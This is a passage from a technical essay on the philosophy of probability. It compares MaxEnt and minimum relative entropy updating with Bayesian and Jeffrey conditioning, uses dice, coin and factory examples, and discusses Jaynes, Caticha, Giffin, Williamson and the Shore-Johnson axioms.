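The last term is the average uncertainty about the cell once one knows the face. For a face with n(x) cells, this uncertainty is at most ln n(x), so MaxEnt over the cells maximises H(x) + Σ p(x) ln n(x), which favours faces with many cells. In Seidenfeld's example, moving from the six-face answer to the 14-cell answer lowers the entropy of the faces from 1.760 to 1.735 but raises the average of ln n(x) from 0.854 to 0.904.

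Relative entropy has a similar chain rule:

D(p(x, c)‖q(x, c)) = D(p(x)‖q(x)) + Σ p(x) D(p(c given x)‖q(c given x))

The constraint concerns only the score, so it doesn't restrict how each face's probability is divided among its cells. Keeping the prior proportions within each face makes the last sum zero, which is its minimum. The remaining problem is the original one on six faces. If the prior gives each face 1/6, MRE returns the first row of the table, regardless of how many cells each face has or how the prior divides the face's probability among them.

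A person who starts with equal probabilities for the 14 cells still gets the last row from MRE, because her prior already has the required mean. Her prior for the faces is (1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3)/14, not 1/6 each. She and the person with the uniform prior over faces can therefore see that they disagreed before they heard about the mean, though MRE does not determine which of them was right.

### Continuous quantities and the choice of variable

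A continuous quantity has no natural number of cells to count, and the problem reappears because the answer depends on which variable describes the quantity. The most direct analogue of Shannon's formula is −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 cm, and a buyer knows nothing else about them. If she describes a cube by its side length x, the integral is greatest for a uniform density over lengths, so a side shorter than 0.5 cm has probability 1/2. If she uses the volume y = x³ instead, the integral is greatest for a uniform density over volumes. A side shorter than 0.5 cm means a volume below 0.125 cm³, so the same event now has probability 1/8.

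Adding a constraint does not remove the conflict. Suppose the buyer learns that the mean side length is 0.5. If she works with lengths, she keeps the uniform density, and the probability that a side is shorter than 0.1 is .100. If she works with volumes, her density, converted back to lengths, is proportional to x² exp(−5.07x), and that probability is .017.

The two integrals differ by a term that depends on the distribution. The integral for y equals the integral for x plus the expected value of ln(dy/dx), which for volumes is

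ln 3 + 2E[ln x]

Maximising the entropy of the volume therefore also favours distributions with a high average of ln x, which makes small cubes less probable.

Relative entropy, unlike the entropy of a density, stays the same when the variable changes. Changing the variable from x to y multiplies the densities p and q by the same factor, dx/dy, which cancels in the ratio p/q. A buyer whose prior is uniform over lengths therefore assigns probability .100 to a side below 0.1, whether she calculates with lengths or volumes. A buyer whose prior is uniform over volumes gets .017 either way. They disagree only because their priors differ.

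### Jaynes's invariant measure

Jaynes knew that −∫ p ln p dx depends on the choice of variable and argued in 1968 that it had never been the right formula. Shannon's theorem applies only to discrete distributions, and no one had derived the integral from it. Jaynes instead started with a discrete distribution and let the number of points grow.

Suppose n points lie along the x axis, with n m(x) points per unit of length near x. The function m integrates to one and describes how densely the points lie in different places. A point near x then has a probability of about p(x)/[n m(x)], and the discrete entropy is approximately

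ln n − ∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/m(x)] dx

The term ln n grows without limit, but it does not depend on p, so we can drop it from the maximisation. This leaves −D(p‖m), which is the continuous version of the identity at the start of the section, with m in place of the uniform distribution. Jaynes called m an "invariant measure". His solution for a moment constraint is m(x) exp(λf(x))/Z, which is the MRE posterior with m in place of the prior.

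Using the formula requires knowing m. Jaynes noted that if a person knows only the range of x, the method gives a density proportional to m. So m has to represent "complete ignorance" of x within that range, and finding it is the old problem of finding a prior for someone who knows nothing.

His proposal was to look for changes to a problem that leave it equivalent to the original one. Suppose two observers want to estimate the rate r at which some event occurs, such as a radioactive decay, and neither has any idea of the time scale. Their watches run at different speeds, so the second observer's rate is c times the first's. Both are in the same state of knowledge, so Jaynes required them to use the same function, m, for their own rates. Converting from one observer's units to the other's gives

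m(r) = c m(cr)

for every positive c. The only solutions are multiples of 1/r. The same kind of argument, applied to a quantity with an unknown location μ and an unknown scale σ, gives a measure proportional to 1/σ.

Jaynes's m comes from the symmetries of the problem, so it is the same for everyone who faces that problem, and new evidence about r does not change it. The prior q in MRE instead reflects everything the person has learned so far, and her posterior after each update becomes her prior for the next.

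The function m also does not have to be a probability distribution. For example, the area under 1/r over all positive rates is infinite. A constraint on the mean multiplies 1/r by exp(λr), but this factor is close to 1 near r = 0, so the area is still infinite whatever λ is. The person needs further information, such as a lowest and highest possible rate, before the method gives her a distribution.

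Gaifman and Vasudevan (2011), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, point out that Jaynes introduced m only to deal with changes of variable. He did not use it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, where he applied Shannon's formula unchanged. Seidenfeld's die example shows that this restriction is hard to defend, because the same ambiguity arises with six faces and 14 cells. In 1968 Jaynes thought maximum entropy might settle the problem of assigning discrete priors.

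### Assigning a distribution and revising one

Jaynes used MaxEnt to assign a distribution to someone who has some information but no distribution yet, whereas MRE revises a distribution that someone already has. A person who uses MaxEnt and then learns something new still has to decide how to revise the resulting distribution, and Jaynes did not propose MRE for that step.

Gaifman and Vasudevan read Jaynes as using a different method for each kind of information. A person conditions on what she learns about which events in the outcome space have occurred, and uses what she learns about the distribution itself as a constraint in MaxEnt. The distribution she gets from MaxEnt is her best guess at the physical probabilities, and it rests on the hypothesis that her constraints include all those operating in the experiment. She conditions on events as long as she accepts this hypothesis. When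 the evidence counts against it, she discards her distribution and chooses a new one by MaxEnt under different constraints. Gaifman and Vasudevan do not think this replacement should be called updating.

They illustrate the procedure with a coin to which someone gives probabilities of 1/3 for 0 and 2/3 for 1. Suppose 100 tosses average 0.50 instead of the expected 0.67. If she treats the tosses as independent with known probabilities, conditioning on this average leaves the probability of a 1 on the next toss at 2/3, because under her hypothesis the past tosses are irrelevant to the next. But the average is about 3.5 standard deviations from its expected value. Jaynes would have her reject the hypothesis, discard the probabilities and choose new ones, in the simplest case with an expected value of 0.50.

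Jaynes's 1968 paper supports this reading. He imagined a Mr. A, who knows two expected values, and a Mr. B, who also knows a third. If experimental results keep differing from Mr. A's predictions, Mr. A can infer that his analysis is missing a constraint, and the pattern of the errors gives him a clue to what it is.

Jaynes concluded that maximum entropy is most useful where its predictions fail. His historical example was the physicist Willard Gibbs's distribution for a system with a given mean energy, which is a MaxEnt distribution. By 1900 physicists knew that this distribution, combined with classical mechanics, gave wrong values for quantities such as heat capacities, and that real systems had less entropy than it predicted. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory. Revising Gibbs's probabilities to fit a new expected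 value would not have produced that discovery, because physicists had to change their account of which states were possible.

For the coin, MRE and starting over with MaxEnt give the same result, since only one distribution on two outcomes has a mean of 0.50. For a die, the results can differ. Suppose someone has used MaxEnt with the single constraint that an even score has probability .7, so that each even face has probability .233 and each odd face .100. Her mean score is 3.7, and she then becomes convinced that it should be 4.5. MRE reweights her current distribution and gives an even score a probability of .758. If she instead discards that distribution and applies MaxEnt to the new mean alone, the probability is .592.

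If she still believes the old figure of .7 is correct, she can impose it together with the new mean. MRE and MaxEnt will then agree again, because her prior differs from the uniform distribution only by an exponential factor that the old constraint also supplies. To start again, she must therefore decide which of her earlier constraints she still accepts. If she instead uses MRE with the mean alone, the old constraint no longer holds exactly but still influences the result. This is useful if her earlier evidence still has some value, but a drawback if she now thinks the .7 was a mistake.

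Gaifman and Vasudevan report that Jaynes referred explicitly to relative entropy only once, as an alternative to the chi-squared statistic for measuring how well a hypothesis fits a sample. They call their account of Jaynes charitable because it relies on how he applied the method and sets aside some of his broader statements about its status. Their own position lies between his and that of a strict Bayesian, who would reduce all learning to conditioning on events. They think new information can often justify revising a prior, with conditioning as the simplest case. But they also think evidence for a hypothesis nobody had imagined can require a break with earlier beliefs that no updating rule describes.

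### Is MaxEnt a special case of MRE?

Caticha and Giffin say that one can interpret Jaynes's maximum entropy method (MaxEnt) as minimum relative entropy with a uniform prior. But they describe MaxEnt as a method "designed to assign rather than update probabilities", and Caticha had already written that Jaynes never meant to update one distribution to another. In a 2021 review, Caticha adds that Jaynes worked from a fixed underlying measure rather than an arbitrary prior.

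The claim is correct as a statement about the formulas. The identity D(p‖u) = ln n − H(p) proves it for finitely many outcomes, and Jaynes's measure m extends it to continuous quantities, provided m can be normalised. The claim is less accurate as a description of how a person's beliefs change, because Jaynes's procedure starts from the same reference distribution every time, while MRE starts from whatever the person currently believes. When the woman with the die starts again, her probability for an even score changes from .7 to .592. Applying MRE to a uniform prior gives her new distribution, but she did not hold a uniform prior just before the change.

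Caticha also uses MRE to determine how strongly one should prefer the best distribution to others that meet the same constraints. He treats the choice between them as another uncertain quantity and applies the method a second time. This gives a probability density over the candidates proportional to exp(−D(p‖q)), relative to a natural measure of volume in the space of distributions. For a single toss of the die with mean 4.5, the density of the straight-line distribution is about 98 percent of that of the MRE distribution, so the preference is very weak. For 1,000 independent tosses considered together, the ratio is about one in a hundred million.

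Caticha compares the step from MaxEnt to his method with the step from maximum likelihood, which selects one parameter value, to Bayes's theorem, which gives every value a probability. The comparison is a little unfair to Jaynes, who had found the same exponential factor in 1968 by counting sequences. Among the possible results of M repetitions that satisfy the constraints, those with the MaxEnt frequencies outnumber those with some other set of frequencies by a factor of roughly exp(M times the difference in entropy). Caticha uses the factor to give probabilities to candidate distributions, which requires no repeated experiment.

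### Uncertainty or preference

Jaynes and Caticha justify maximising an entropy in different ways. For Jaynes, Shannon's theorem established entropy as a measure of uncertainty, or missing information, so maximising it gives the noncommittal distribution he wanted. In *Some random observations* (*Synthese*, 1985), he called the principle a mathematical model of everyday common-sense reasoning. He expected the objections of people with conventional statistical training to disappear in time.

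Caticha doubts that Shannon's axioms can support this. One of them, the grouping property, relates the entropy of a set of outcomes to the entropies of its subsets. He finds it reasonable but asks whether it is necessary. Other axioms lead to other entropies, and he also asks why one should not measure uncertainty by, say, the standard deviation. For a die with a mean of 4.5, the distribution with the greatest standard deviation gives face 1 a probability of .3, face 6 a probability of .7, and the other faces zero. Few people would call that noncommittal, so the standard deviation is a poor measure for Jaynes's purpose. But this judgment relies on a prior sense of what a noncommittal distribution looks like, and Caticha notes that Shannon entropy also conflicts with intuition in some examples.

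His alternative starts by ranking the candidate posteriors. Giving each one a number makes the ranking transitive, so someone who prefers p₁ to p₂ and p₂ to p₃ also prefers p₁ to p₃. "Entropy" is just the name of that number, so in this approach, as Caticha and Giffin put it, "*Entropy needs no interpretation*." One maximises it because the best candidate has the highest number. Its formula comes from requiring that the ranking give the right answer in certain simple cases, for instance that a person with no new information keep her prior.

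This avoids the dispute over whether entropy measures ignorance. It also explains why the prior appears in the formula, since a ranking designed for revising beliefs has to depend on what the beliefs were. But the formula now depends on the choice of simple cases. In 2003 Caticha himself held that a different set would lead to a different entropy, and that no single formula could handle all information of this kind. Three years later, he and Giffin argued for a unique formula.

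### Where the prior comes from

MRE does not determine the first prior. The current prior may come from an earlier update, but that update needed a prior too, so the first one must come from some other source. Two people with different priors who accept the same constraint will generally end with different posteriors, and MRE provides no way to judge which prior was better.

Caticha accepts this. He writes that the method, like Bayes's theorem, is objective in how it processes information, not in the probabilities one starts with. He rejects the idea that maximum entropy turns constraints directly into objective probabilities, because the calculation always assumes equal prior probabilities. He advises giving a very small but positive probability to anything one cannot rule out with certainty, because neither MRE nor Bayes's theorem can raise a probability from zero.

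Jaynes wanted priors that everyone with the same information must share, so he could not leave the prior open, and he rejected the view that personal opinion may fill the gap. His method of equivalent problems goes some way towards this goal, but it needs a problem with enough symmetry. For example, if a person estimating a location μ and a scale σ regards only a change of scale as leaving the problem equivalent, the method gives the prior k(μ)/σ, where k can be any function.

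Even where the method gives a definite answer, the answer depends on exactly what the person knows. Jaynes applied it to the unknown probability θ that an experiment succeeds. He imagined a population whose members have read conflicting newspapers and hold every kind of opinion about θ. They all receive the same new piece of evidence and update by Bayes's theorem. Jaynes argued that if the population as a whole is completely confused, the overall distribution of opinions should not change. This requires a density proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which is highest near 0 and 1. Bayes and Laplace had used a uniform density, which became the traditional choice.

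The two densities lead to different conclusions from small samples. Suppose a chemist finds a jar of an unknown compound and one small sample of it dissolves in water. With the uniform density, the probability that the next sample dissolves is only 2/3. Jaynes thought that any chemist would infer that the whole jar is soluble, and his density puts nearly all the weight on that conclusion. After one success and one failure, Jaynes's density becomes the uniform one. He concluded that the uniform density suits someone who already knows that both results are physically possible, and that his own suits someone who does not yet know this. Choosing between them requires a judgement about the experiment before either MaxEnt or MRE can be applied.

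## How does the rule treat observed data, and does the order of information matter?

People often learn by observing events, such as an odd score or eight heads in ten tosses, and the standard rule for such information is conditioning. An observation is also a constraint, because it requires the posterior to give the observed event probability 1. With that constraint alone, MRE and conditioning agree, so a person doesn't have to choose between two rules. They can disagree if she also requires the posterior to keep an expected value that she learned earlier.

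### Conditioning as a special case

P. M. Williams's proof of 1980 takes only a little algebra. Let E be an event with positive prior probability, and let q(·|E) be the prior conditioned on E. If p gives E probability 1, every outcome that p allows is in E, where q(x) equals q(E) times the conditioned prior. Substituting this into the relative entropy gives

D(p‖q) = D(p‖q(·|E)) − ln q(E)

The term −ln q(E) is the same for every candidate p, and D(p‖q(·|E)) reaches its minimum, zero, only when p is the conditioned prior. So among distributions that make E certain, the conditioned prior is the closest to q.

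After learning that an event E occurred, the revised distribution has relative entropy −ln q(E) to q, so a less probable event requires a larger revision. For a fair die, the relative entropy is ln 2, or 0.693, after learning that the score is even, and ln 6, or 1.792, after learning that it is 6. Learning that the mean was 4.5 gave only 0.178.

Conditioning on E is a limiting case of the exponential formula, because λ, here the change in the log odds of E, grows without limit as the required probability of E approaches 1. If E has a prior probability of .5, λ = 5 gives a posterior probability of .993.

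If q(E) = 0, then −ln q(E) is infinite and MRE cannot rank the candidates. Conditioning fails too, because its formula becomes 0/0. This matters for continuous measurements, where each exact reading has prior probability zero. The usual remedy is to condition on a narrow interval around the reading and let the interval shrink. The relative entropy then grows without bound, but the posterior can still converge. Its limit may depend on how the intervals shrink, so the person has to specify how they shrink as part of the problem.

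### Uncertain observations

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for observations that fall short of certainty, such as a glimpse of a die in bad light. The glimpse gives new probabilities w₁, …, wₖ to the events E₁, …, Eₖ of a partition, and Jeffrey conditioning leaves the probabilities within each event in their old proportions. Williams showed that MRE does the same. The chain rule used earlier for the split die gives

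D(p‖q) = Σ wᵢ ln[wᵢ/q(Eᵢ)] + Σ wᵢ D(p(·|Eᵢ)‖q(·|Eᵢ))

Suppose an observation sets the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive events Eᵢ to wᵢ. The relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the prior q is then the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the wᵢ and q(Eᵢ), so the observation determines it. The second measures how much the probabilities conditional on each Eᵢ have changed, and it is zero, its minimum, when they stay as they were. The rule therefore multiplies the prior probability of each outcome in Eᵢ by wᵢ/q(Eᵢ). If one of the wᵢ is 1, this is ordinary conditioning on that event.

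### Learning about a parameter from data

In statistics, the observation and the quantity of interest are usually different things. One observes x, the result of some tosses, in order to learn about θ, the coin's chance of heads. Caticha and Giffin point out that Bayes's theorem by itself does not tell anyone to change her mind. It is an identity that relates the conditional probabilities within her old distribution:

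q(θ|x) = q(θ) q(x|θ) / q(x)

Someone who sees the value x' needs a further assumption to revise her beliefs, namely that her new probability for θ should equal her old probability for θ given x'. Caticha and Giffin call this assumption Bayes's rule and derive it from minimum relative entropy.

Their derivation works with the joint distribution of x and θ. Observing x' requires the posterior probability of x to be 1 at x' and 0 at every other value, which gives one constraint, and one multiplier λ(x), for each possible value of x. The general solution from earlier then has the form

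p(x, θ) = q(x, θ) exp(λ(x)) / Z

Summing over θ turns the right-hand side into q(x) exp(λ(x))/Z, which has to meet the constraints. The factor exp(λ(x))/Z must therefore be 1/q(x') at x' and 0 elsewhere, which leaves

p(θ) = q(x', θ)/q(x') = q(θ|x')

For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is .2, .5 or .8, each with probability 1/3, and one toss comes up heads.

| Prior joint probability | θ = .2 | θ = .5 | θ = .8 | Total |
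|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | .067 | .167 | .267 | .500 |
| Tails | .267 | .167 | .067 | .500 |

Observing heads sets the tails row to zero and doubles the heads row, so the posterior for θ is (.133, .333, .533). If the observer had been only 80 percent sure of seeing heads, Jeffrey conditioning would average the posteriors for heads and tails with weights .8 and .2, giving (.213, .333, .453).

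Giffin and Caticha treat the likelihood q(x|θ) as prior information, because the observer knows how the tosses depend on θ before she sees any of them. The new information changes the probability of x but does not change the probability of θ given x. Giffin (2008) recovers Laplace's rule of succession this way in his doctoral dissertation, *Maximum Entropy*. If θ is the chance of a particular face and has a flat prior, the posterior mean of θ is (m + 1)/(n + 2) after that face comes up m times in n tosses.

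In a more recent result about Jeffrey conditioning, relative entropy measures how well predictions fit the data, whereas in Williams's it measures how close the posterior stays to the prior. In *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025), an observer sees the outputs of a noisy channel and estimates the distribution of its inputs by applying Jeffrey's rule repeatedly, with the observed output frequencies as the new probabilities. The paper proves that no step increases the relative entropy of the observed frequencies with respect to those her current distribution predicts. Suppose each toss uses a coin drawn afresh from the three kinds above, and 80 percent of the tosses are heads. One update raises the predicted frequency of heads from .5 to .572 and lowers this relative entropy from 0.193 to 0.116.

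### Data and an expected value together

Giffin and Caticha's main interest is in a person who has both an observation x' and a required expected value for some function of the parameter, E[f(θ)] = F. Minimising the relative entropy under both constraints gives a posterior proportional to q(x, θ) exp(λ(x) + βf(θ)), where β is the multiplier for the expected value. The observation again removes every value of x except x', leaving

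p(θ) = q(θ) q(x'|θ) exp(βf(θ)) / ζ

Here ζ is the sum over θ of the three factors in the numerator. The formula is the prior times the likelihood times the familiar exponential factor, and Giffin and Caticha call it the canonical form. The equation for β is

d ln ζ/dβ = F

The likelihood appears inside ζ, so β depends on the data. In effect, one conditions on x' and then applies MRE to the result. If the conditioned distribution already has the required mean, β is zero and the update reduces to Bayes's rule.

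Suppose the person with the three-valued coin requires the mean of θ to be .5 after seeing heads. Conditioning alone gives a mean of .62. Bringing it back to .5 requires β = −2.31, which gives the posterior (.308, .385, .308). After tails, β would be +2.31 and the posterior would be the same. The required mean cancels the toss's evidence about the direction of the bias, leaving only the higher probability of a fair coin.

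Giffin works through a larger example in *From Physics to Economics* (2009). A factory makes three kinds of bouncy ball, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and ships them in boxes. The average number on the balls in each box is supposed to be 2.3, but a sample of 20 from one box contains 11 balls of kind 1, 2 of kind 2 and 7 of kind 3. With a flat prior over the proportions in the box, Giffin finds β = 14.12.

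| Estimated proportion | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Mean number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample frequencies | .550 | .100 | .350 | 1.80 |
| Bayes's rule, no constraint on the mean | .522 | .130 | .348 | 1.83 |
| Canonical form with mean 2.3 | .294 | .112 | .594 | 2.30 |
| MRE with the sample frequencies as prior | .302 | .097 | .602 | 2.30 |

The last row is an estimate from large-deviation theory, which studies the probabilities of rare averages in large samples. Giffin objects that this estimate is valid only for very large samples and gives a single set of proportions, while the canonical form gives a whole distribution and so shows how uncertain the proportions are. Showing the uncertainty is a real advantage, although the two sets of proportions are close.

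Both rows with a mean of 2.3 make kind 3 about twice as common as kind 1, although the sample contained more of kind 1 than kind 3. If the proportions in the canonical row were right, a sample mean of 1.8 would be about 2.5 standard deviations below 2.3. Someone with that sample might reasonably doubt that the figure of 2.3 applies to this box, but the canonical form treats it as certain, so no amount of data can count against it.

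### Why the order can matter

In an earlier example, a person assigned a probability of .7 to an even score on a die and then imposed a mean of 4.5 alone. She could also start from a fair-die prior and impose the two constraints in the opposite order, or both at once.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | P(even) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even score first, then mean | .040 | .125 | .072 | .226 | .130 | .407 | .758 | 4.50 |
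| Mean first, then even score | .040 | .093 | .084 | .196 | .176 | .411 | .700 | 4.61 |
| Both together | .046 | .108 | .088 | .204 | .166 | .388 | .700 | 4.50 |

Each update enforces only its own constraint, so earlier constraints may no longer hold at the end. When an update raises the multiplier for one quantity, the mean of another changes at a rate equal to their covariance. For example, high scores on a die are slightly more likely to be even, so raising the mean score also raises the probability of an even score. If the constraints concern quantities that are independent under the prior, such as the scores of two separate dice, neither update affects the other's constraint, so the order doesn't matter.

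Giffin and Caticha call constraints commuting when imposing them in sequence gives the same result as imposing them together. Observations commute in this sense. If a person tosses a coin twice, the results are values of different variables, x₁ and x₂, and Giffin and Caticha warn against using one letter for both. Learning x₂ doesn't undo what she learned about x₁. MRE guarantees this because an observation gives probability zero to everything incompatible with it, and the rule never raises a probability from zero. Some critics have complained that later information cannot revise such a constraint. Giffin accepts this and replies that nobody can "un-perform" an experiment. An observer who might have misread the result should use Jeffrey conditioning instead.

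The same property explains why the order matters when a person has one observation and one expected value. If she imposes the observation first, it still holds after she imposes the expected value, so she gets the canonical form. If she imposes the expected value first, conditioning on the observation usually changes the mean. For the coin, imposing a mean of .5 before the toss changes nothing, because the prior already has that mean. Conditioning on heads then gives (.133, .333, .533), with a mean of .62, instead of the canonical (.308, .385, .308).

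Williams identified a case in which the number of steps never matters. Suppose the constraints are linear, meaning that they set expected values, and each new set of constraints includes the old ones. Then updating in stages gives the same result as updating once with the final set. The Pythagorean identity from earlier supplies a proof. If p₁ is the result of the first update and r is any distribution that meets the final constraints, r also meets the first ones, so

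D(r‖q) = D(r‖p₁) + D(p₁‖q)

The last term does not depend on r, so the r closest to p₁ is also the r closest to q. In the die example, a person who has already imposed the probability of an even score can still reach the third row of the table, but she has to impose both constraints in her second update, not just the mean.

This result need not hold for bounds. In the earlier example, two normal quantities have prior means of zero and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a person first learns that the first mean is at least 0.5, and then also that the second mean is exactly 1. The first update moves the means to 0.5 and 0.4, and the second moves them to 0.98 and 1. Imposing both conditions at once gives 0.8 and 1. The results differ because, in the first update, she set the first mean to exactly 0.5, though she had learned only that it was at least 0.5. She then used this more precise value as part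 of her prior for the second update.

### Two problems about a dice factory

A person with two constraints therefore has to decide whether the old one should still hold after the new one arrives. Giffin and Caticha illustrate the decision with a factory that makes loaded dice. Quality control is poor, so each die has its own unknown probabilities θ₁ to θ₆. But averaged over the factory's output, face 2 is twice as likely as face 5:

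E[θ₂] = 2E[θ₅]

In the notation used so far, f is θ₂ − 2θ₅ and F is 0.

In the first problem, a customer buys one die. She starts with a flat prior over the possible values of θ and imposes the factory's ratio. This requires a λ of about 1.73 and makes her expected probabilities .220 for face 2, .110 for face 5 and .167 for each of the others. She then tosses the die n times and updates her beliefs about it from the counts.

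Giffin and Caticha argue that she should update sequentially. The ratio describes the factory as a whole and the tosses describe her die, so the tosses take precedence where the two conflict. This is the standard Bayesian procedure, in which the factory information determines the prior and Bayes's theorem updates it on the tosses. Suppose 20 tosses include two 2s, six 5s and three of each other face. Her expected probabilities are then .126 for face 2 and .244 for face 5. With a flat prior and no factory information, they would have been .115 and .269. The ratio still has a small effect, which fades with more tosses. If she instead imposed the ratio after seeing the counts, she would have to expect twice as many 2s as 5s from this die, even after a thousand tosses that showed the opposite.

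In the second problem, a quality control engineer wants to know about the factory's whole output. He is told the same ratio, but he also collects his own data. In the clearer version in Giffin's dissertation, the engineer picks n dice at random and tosses each once. The parameter θ now describes the overall population of dice. Giffin and Caticha treat the counts as adding to the ratio rather than replacing it, so they impose both together and use the canonical form.

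Both posteriors are the prior times the likelihood times an exponential in f. In the customer's posterior, λ makes the ratio hold before the data are taken into account, while in the engineer's, β makes it hold afterwards. So even with the same counts and prior as the customer, the engineer must still expect 2s to be twice as likely as 5s.

The choice between sequential and simultaneous updating depends on whether the expected value and the data are about the same thing, not on whether the question is about one item or the whole output. In Giffin's bouncy-ball example, the sample comes from one box. If the average of 2.3 describes only the factory, sequential updating is right. If the average also describes that box, Giffin imposes both constraints together.

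The engineer's problem is less convincing than the customer's. If the ratio is a known fact about the factory's average probabilities, and θ stands for those averages, then θ₂ should equal 2θ₅ exactly. The canonical form only requires the ratio to hold on average over the engineer's uncertainty about θ, so it gives positive probability density to values he knows are false. Giffin and Caticha present the example as a problem that Bayes's rule cannot solve, but on this reading the engineer can solve it with Bayes's rule by restricting his prior to values of θ with the right ratio and conditioning on the counts.

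### Keeping the mean after an odd roll

Teddy Seidenfeld used a simpler example to show that MRE with a retained constraint can conflict with conditioning. A person gives each face of a die probability 1/6, on the basis of an expected score of 3.5. She then learns that the roll was odd. Conditioning gives 1/3 to each of 1, 3 and 5, with a mean of 3. If she continues to require a mean of 3.5, MRE gives

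p(1) = .216, p(3) = .318, p(5) = .466

The original constraint had no effect on the fair-die prior, but after the observation it makes 5 more than twice as probable as 1.

In *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, the philosopher Jon Williamson (2009) gives four conditions that together guarantee that the two methods agree, a result he traces to Williams and Seidenfeld. The new information must be an event in the outcome space. It must impose no constraint except that this event has probability 1. It must be consistent with the existing constraints, and the conditioned distribution must satisfy the existing constraints.

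Seidenfeld's example fails only the last condition, because the conditioned distribution has a mean of 3 instead of 3.5. If the person had learned that the score was 1, 2, 5 or 6, conditioning would have given each a probability of 1/4 and kept the mean at 3.5, so both methods would have agreed. Williams's decomposition shows why the last condition is enough when the others hold. Of all distributions that make the event certain, the conditioned prior is the closest to the prior, so if it also meets the old constraints, it is the closest of those that do both.

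Critics have usually counted such disagreements with conditioning against maximum entropy, since conditioning is the better-established rule. Williamson argues instead that conditioning is safe only where its result agrees with maximum entropy. He calls conditioning conservative, because it is meant to preserve earlier degrees of belief. He calls his own method foundational, because a person works out her probabilities afresh from her current evidence, by maximising entropy under all the constraints the evidence imposes. With this method, the order in which the evidence arrived cannot matter, but she needs a complete list of what she still accepts.

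Whether 3.5 belongs on the list after an odd roll depends on what the figure means. If it describes the die, it is still true after the roll, but it implies nothing about the average of the odd scores. She would be wrong to require her expectation for this roll to equal 3.5, just as the customer would be wrong to require her own die to have the factory's ratio. But if a trusted source has studied the roll, knows that it was odd, and reports an expected score of 3.5 for it, the figure does apply to her problem, and the probabilities .216, .318 and .466 are a reasonable response.

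### Who decides which constraints still apply?

Giffin and Caticha give a general version of this reply. Some authors find it unacceptable that the same constraints can lead to different conclusions when applied in a different order. Giffin and Caticha call this a "feature" of the method, because a different order conveys different information. They would update sequentially if the new information makes the old constraint obsolete, and simultaneously if the old constraint remains valid. *The Inferential Design of Entropy and its Application to Quantum Measurements* (2018) adopts the same policy for quantum states, where constraints also do not commute.

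The reply explains why the two procedures give different answers, but it relies too much on order. Suppose two letters describe the same die, one stating that the mean score is 4.5 and the other that an even score has probability .7. If the post delivers them in the wrong order, the die and the reliability of each letter are unchanged, but a person who applies the rule to each letter as she opens it will reach a different posterior. The order of arrival is relevant only if it indicates which statement supersedes the other, and often it does not.

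"Obsolete" is also a misleading word for the factory's ratio, which remains true after the customer tosses her die. She could follow Giffin and Caticha's own advice about repeated experiments and use one set of variables for the factory's averages and another for her die. She could then keep the ratio as a constraint on the factory's averages, while the tosses would mainly affect her beliefs about the die. She would need a prior for how much the dice vary.

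Anyone who plans to keep a moment constraint regardless of the data faces a further difficulty. The person with the three-valued coin gives θ = .5 a probability of .333. If she insists on a mean of .5 after the toss, she will raise that probability to .385 whether the coin lands heads or tails. She knows this in advance, so it is hard to see why she should wait for the toss. She could also lose money, because if her probabilities are her prices, she will now sell for 33 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if θ is .5, and buy it back for 38 cents after either outcome.

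Arguments of this kind, which philosophers call diachronic Dutch books, are a common defence of conditioning. Williamson rejects them because he thinks a bettor can, in certain circumstances, exploit a person however she changes her beliefs. But the example is awkward even without the bets, because the person in it has a present probability that differs from the one she is certain to adopt next, though she has no reason to think her present beliefs are mistaken. The same objection applies to the engineer who intends to keep the factory's ratio after his tests, but not to someone who first hears of the expected value after the observation and had no plan to impose it.

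Relative entropy ranks the distributions that meet a given list of constraints, but it does not determine which constraints belong on the list. Giffin and Caticha accept that when new information arrives, one must reconsider whether the old constraint remains valid, and they attribute mistakes at this stage to misuse of the method. Williamson suggests that when pieces of evidence conflict, the more entrenched ones might override the others, but his argument does not cover how a person should revise her evidence. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2023), he has a separate norm about evidence set the constraints, and entropy only selects among the distributions that norm allows. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* argues that any verdict on whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on how one turns information into constraints.

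Conditioning leaves less to decide at this stage, because a person who conditions carries forward her whole distribution without keeping a separate list of expected values. Her earlier information affects the result only through the prior and the likelihood. She had to make the corresponding judgements when she chose them, such as how closely a single die resembles the factory's average. Conditioning cannot restore a possibility she left out then.

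## Why relative entropy and not some other measure of closeness?

Relative entropy is one of many measures of how far a posterior lies from a prior. Another is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and for a fair die with a required mean of 4.5, minimising it gives the straight-line distribution instead of the MRE one. John Shore and Rodney Johnson argued in 1980 that measures that give different posteriors from relative entropy make the result depend on how a person sets up the calculation. Most of the later debate concerns one of their axioms, which may be too strong. A separate argument, from decision theory, is based on the losses of a forecaster who has to announce probabilities.

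### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Write q∘I for the posterior that a method produces from a prior q and information I, where I consists of expected values. Shore and Johnson assumed that the method works by minimising some function H(p, q) subject to the constraints. They then required the method to give consistent results whenever there is more than one way to use the same information:

- Uniqueness: q∘I is a single distribution.
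- Invariance: if T is a change of variable, then (Tq)∘(TI) = T(q∘I).
- System independence: if the prior is a product q₁q₂, I₁ concerns only the first system and I₂ only the second, then (q₁q₂)∘(I₁ and I₂) = (q₁∘I₁)(q₂∘I₂).
- Subset independence: if the outcomes divide into disjoint sets S₁, S₂ and so on, and Iᵢ concerns only the probabilities conditional on Sᵢ, then the posterior conditional on Sᵢ is qᵢ∘Iᵢ, where qᵢ is the prior conditional on Sᵢ. This holds even if the person also learns the total probability of each set.

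A die can illustrate subset independence. Suppose a player starts out believing that a die is fair, then learns that a score of 3 or less has probability .4 and that the average of those low scores is 2.2. She has learned nothing about how 4, 5 and 6 compare with each other, so they should stay equally likely, at .2 each. She should be able to find the proportions among 1, 2 and 3 by considering those three faces alone.

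### From the axioms to the logarithm

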